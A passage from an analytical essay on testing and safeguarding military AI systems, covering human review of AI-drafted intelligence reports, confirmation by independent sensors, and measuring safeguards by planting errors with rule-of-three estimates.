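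Even a panel of experts might never agree on what an opponent intends. If testers used only the cases on which the experts agreed, they would leave out the ambiguous ones, where a misjudgment is most likely.

Testers could instead grade what they can check without knowing the opponent's intentions, such as whether a report's claims match its sources, whether it mentions evidence against its conclusion, and whether rewording the question changes the answer. A check against the sources might well have caught the report about the Chinese ship. These tests cover only some of the ways to misjudge an opponent, because a report can represent every source correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion.

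### Limiting what a wrong answer can do

Even if nobody can establish a system's failure rate in crises, it may be possible to argue that the system is safe because its errors can do little harm. Making errors less severe lowers expected harm even when the error rate is unknown. American warning officers held thousands of routine conferences over data that nearly all turned out to be harmless, which was tolerable because the immediate result was a conversation.

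A military could apply the same principle to AI. It could allow a model to draft an intelligence report but not distribute it, and require a person to open the original source before approving the report. It could let image-recognition software put a vehicle on a review list but not on a target list. For nuclear warning, it could require confirmation from a different kind of sensor that does not share software with the first.

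The main advantage of such safeguards is that testers can measure them by planting wrong answers instead of waiting for a rare failure. If officers caught all of 300 planted errors, the upper limit on the share they miss would be 1 per cent by the rule of three. Suppose the software had also handled 100 crisis cases without an error, which by the same rule puts the upper limit on its error rate at 3 per cent. If the officers' failures were independent of the software's, testers could be about 90 per cent confident that an error would get through in no more than three cases in 10,000. To establish the same limit from complete cases alone, they would need about 7,700 cases without an error getting through.

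However, the officers' mistakes are probably not independent of the software's. An image that misleads the software may also mislead an officer, especially if the software has already labelled it. Planted errors would have to be as convincing as real ones, and officers who knew about the test would look harder than usual. Testers would need to hide the planted errors among ordinary work and make sure nobody acted on them.

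A safeguard makes a poor error rate less dangerous, but commanders still need a rough idea of that rate to know whether the safeguard is good enough. Suppose a safeguard lets through one in every 10,000 wrong warnings. If the software produces one wrong warning a day, there is a 3.6 per cent chance that at least one gets through in a year. If it produces one a century, the yearly chance is one in a million.

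A limit on severity also has to cover visible precautions, such as the aircraft that took off during the American false alarms, because the other side may react to them. The limit does little about attacks that software misses, because there is no false warning for an officer to stop. A military therefore needs other sources that can raise the alarm independently.

Time pressure is probably the greatest threat to this approach. Opening the original source takes minutes, and a second sensor may not see a missile until well after launch. Leaders who fear losing their forces to a first strike may be tempted to drop these requirements in a crisis. If they did, they could no longer argue that the system's errors could do little harm, and they would have no reliable failure rate to use instead.
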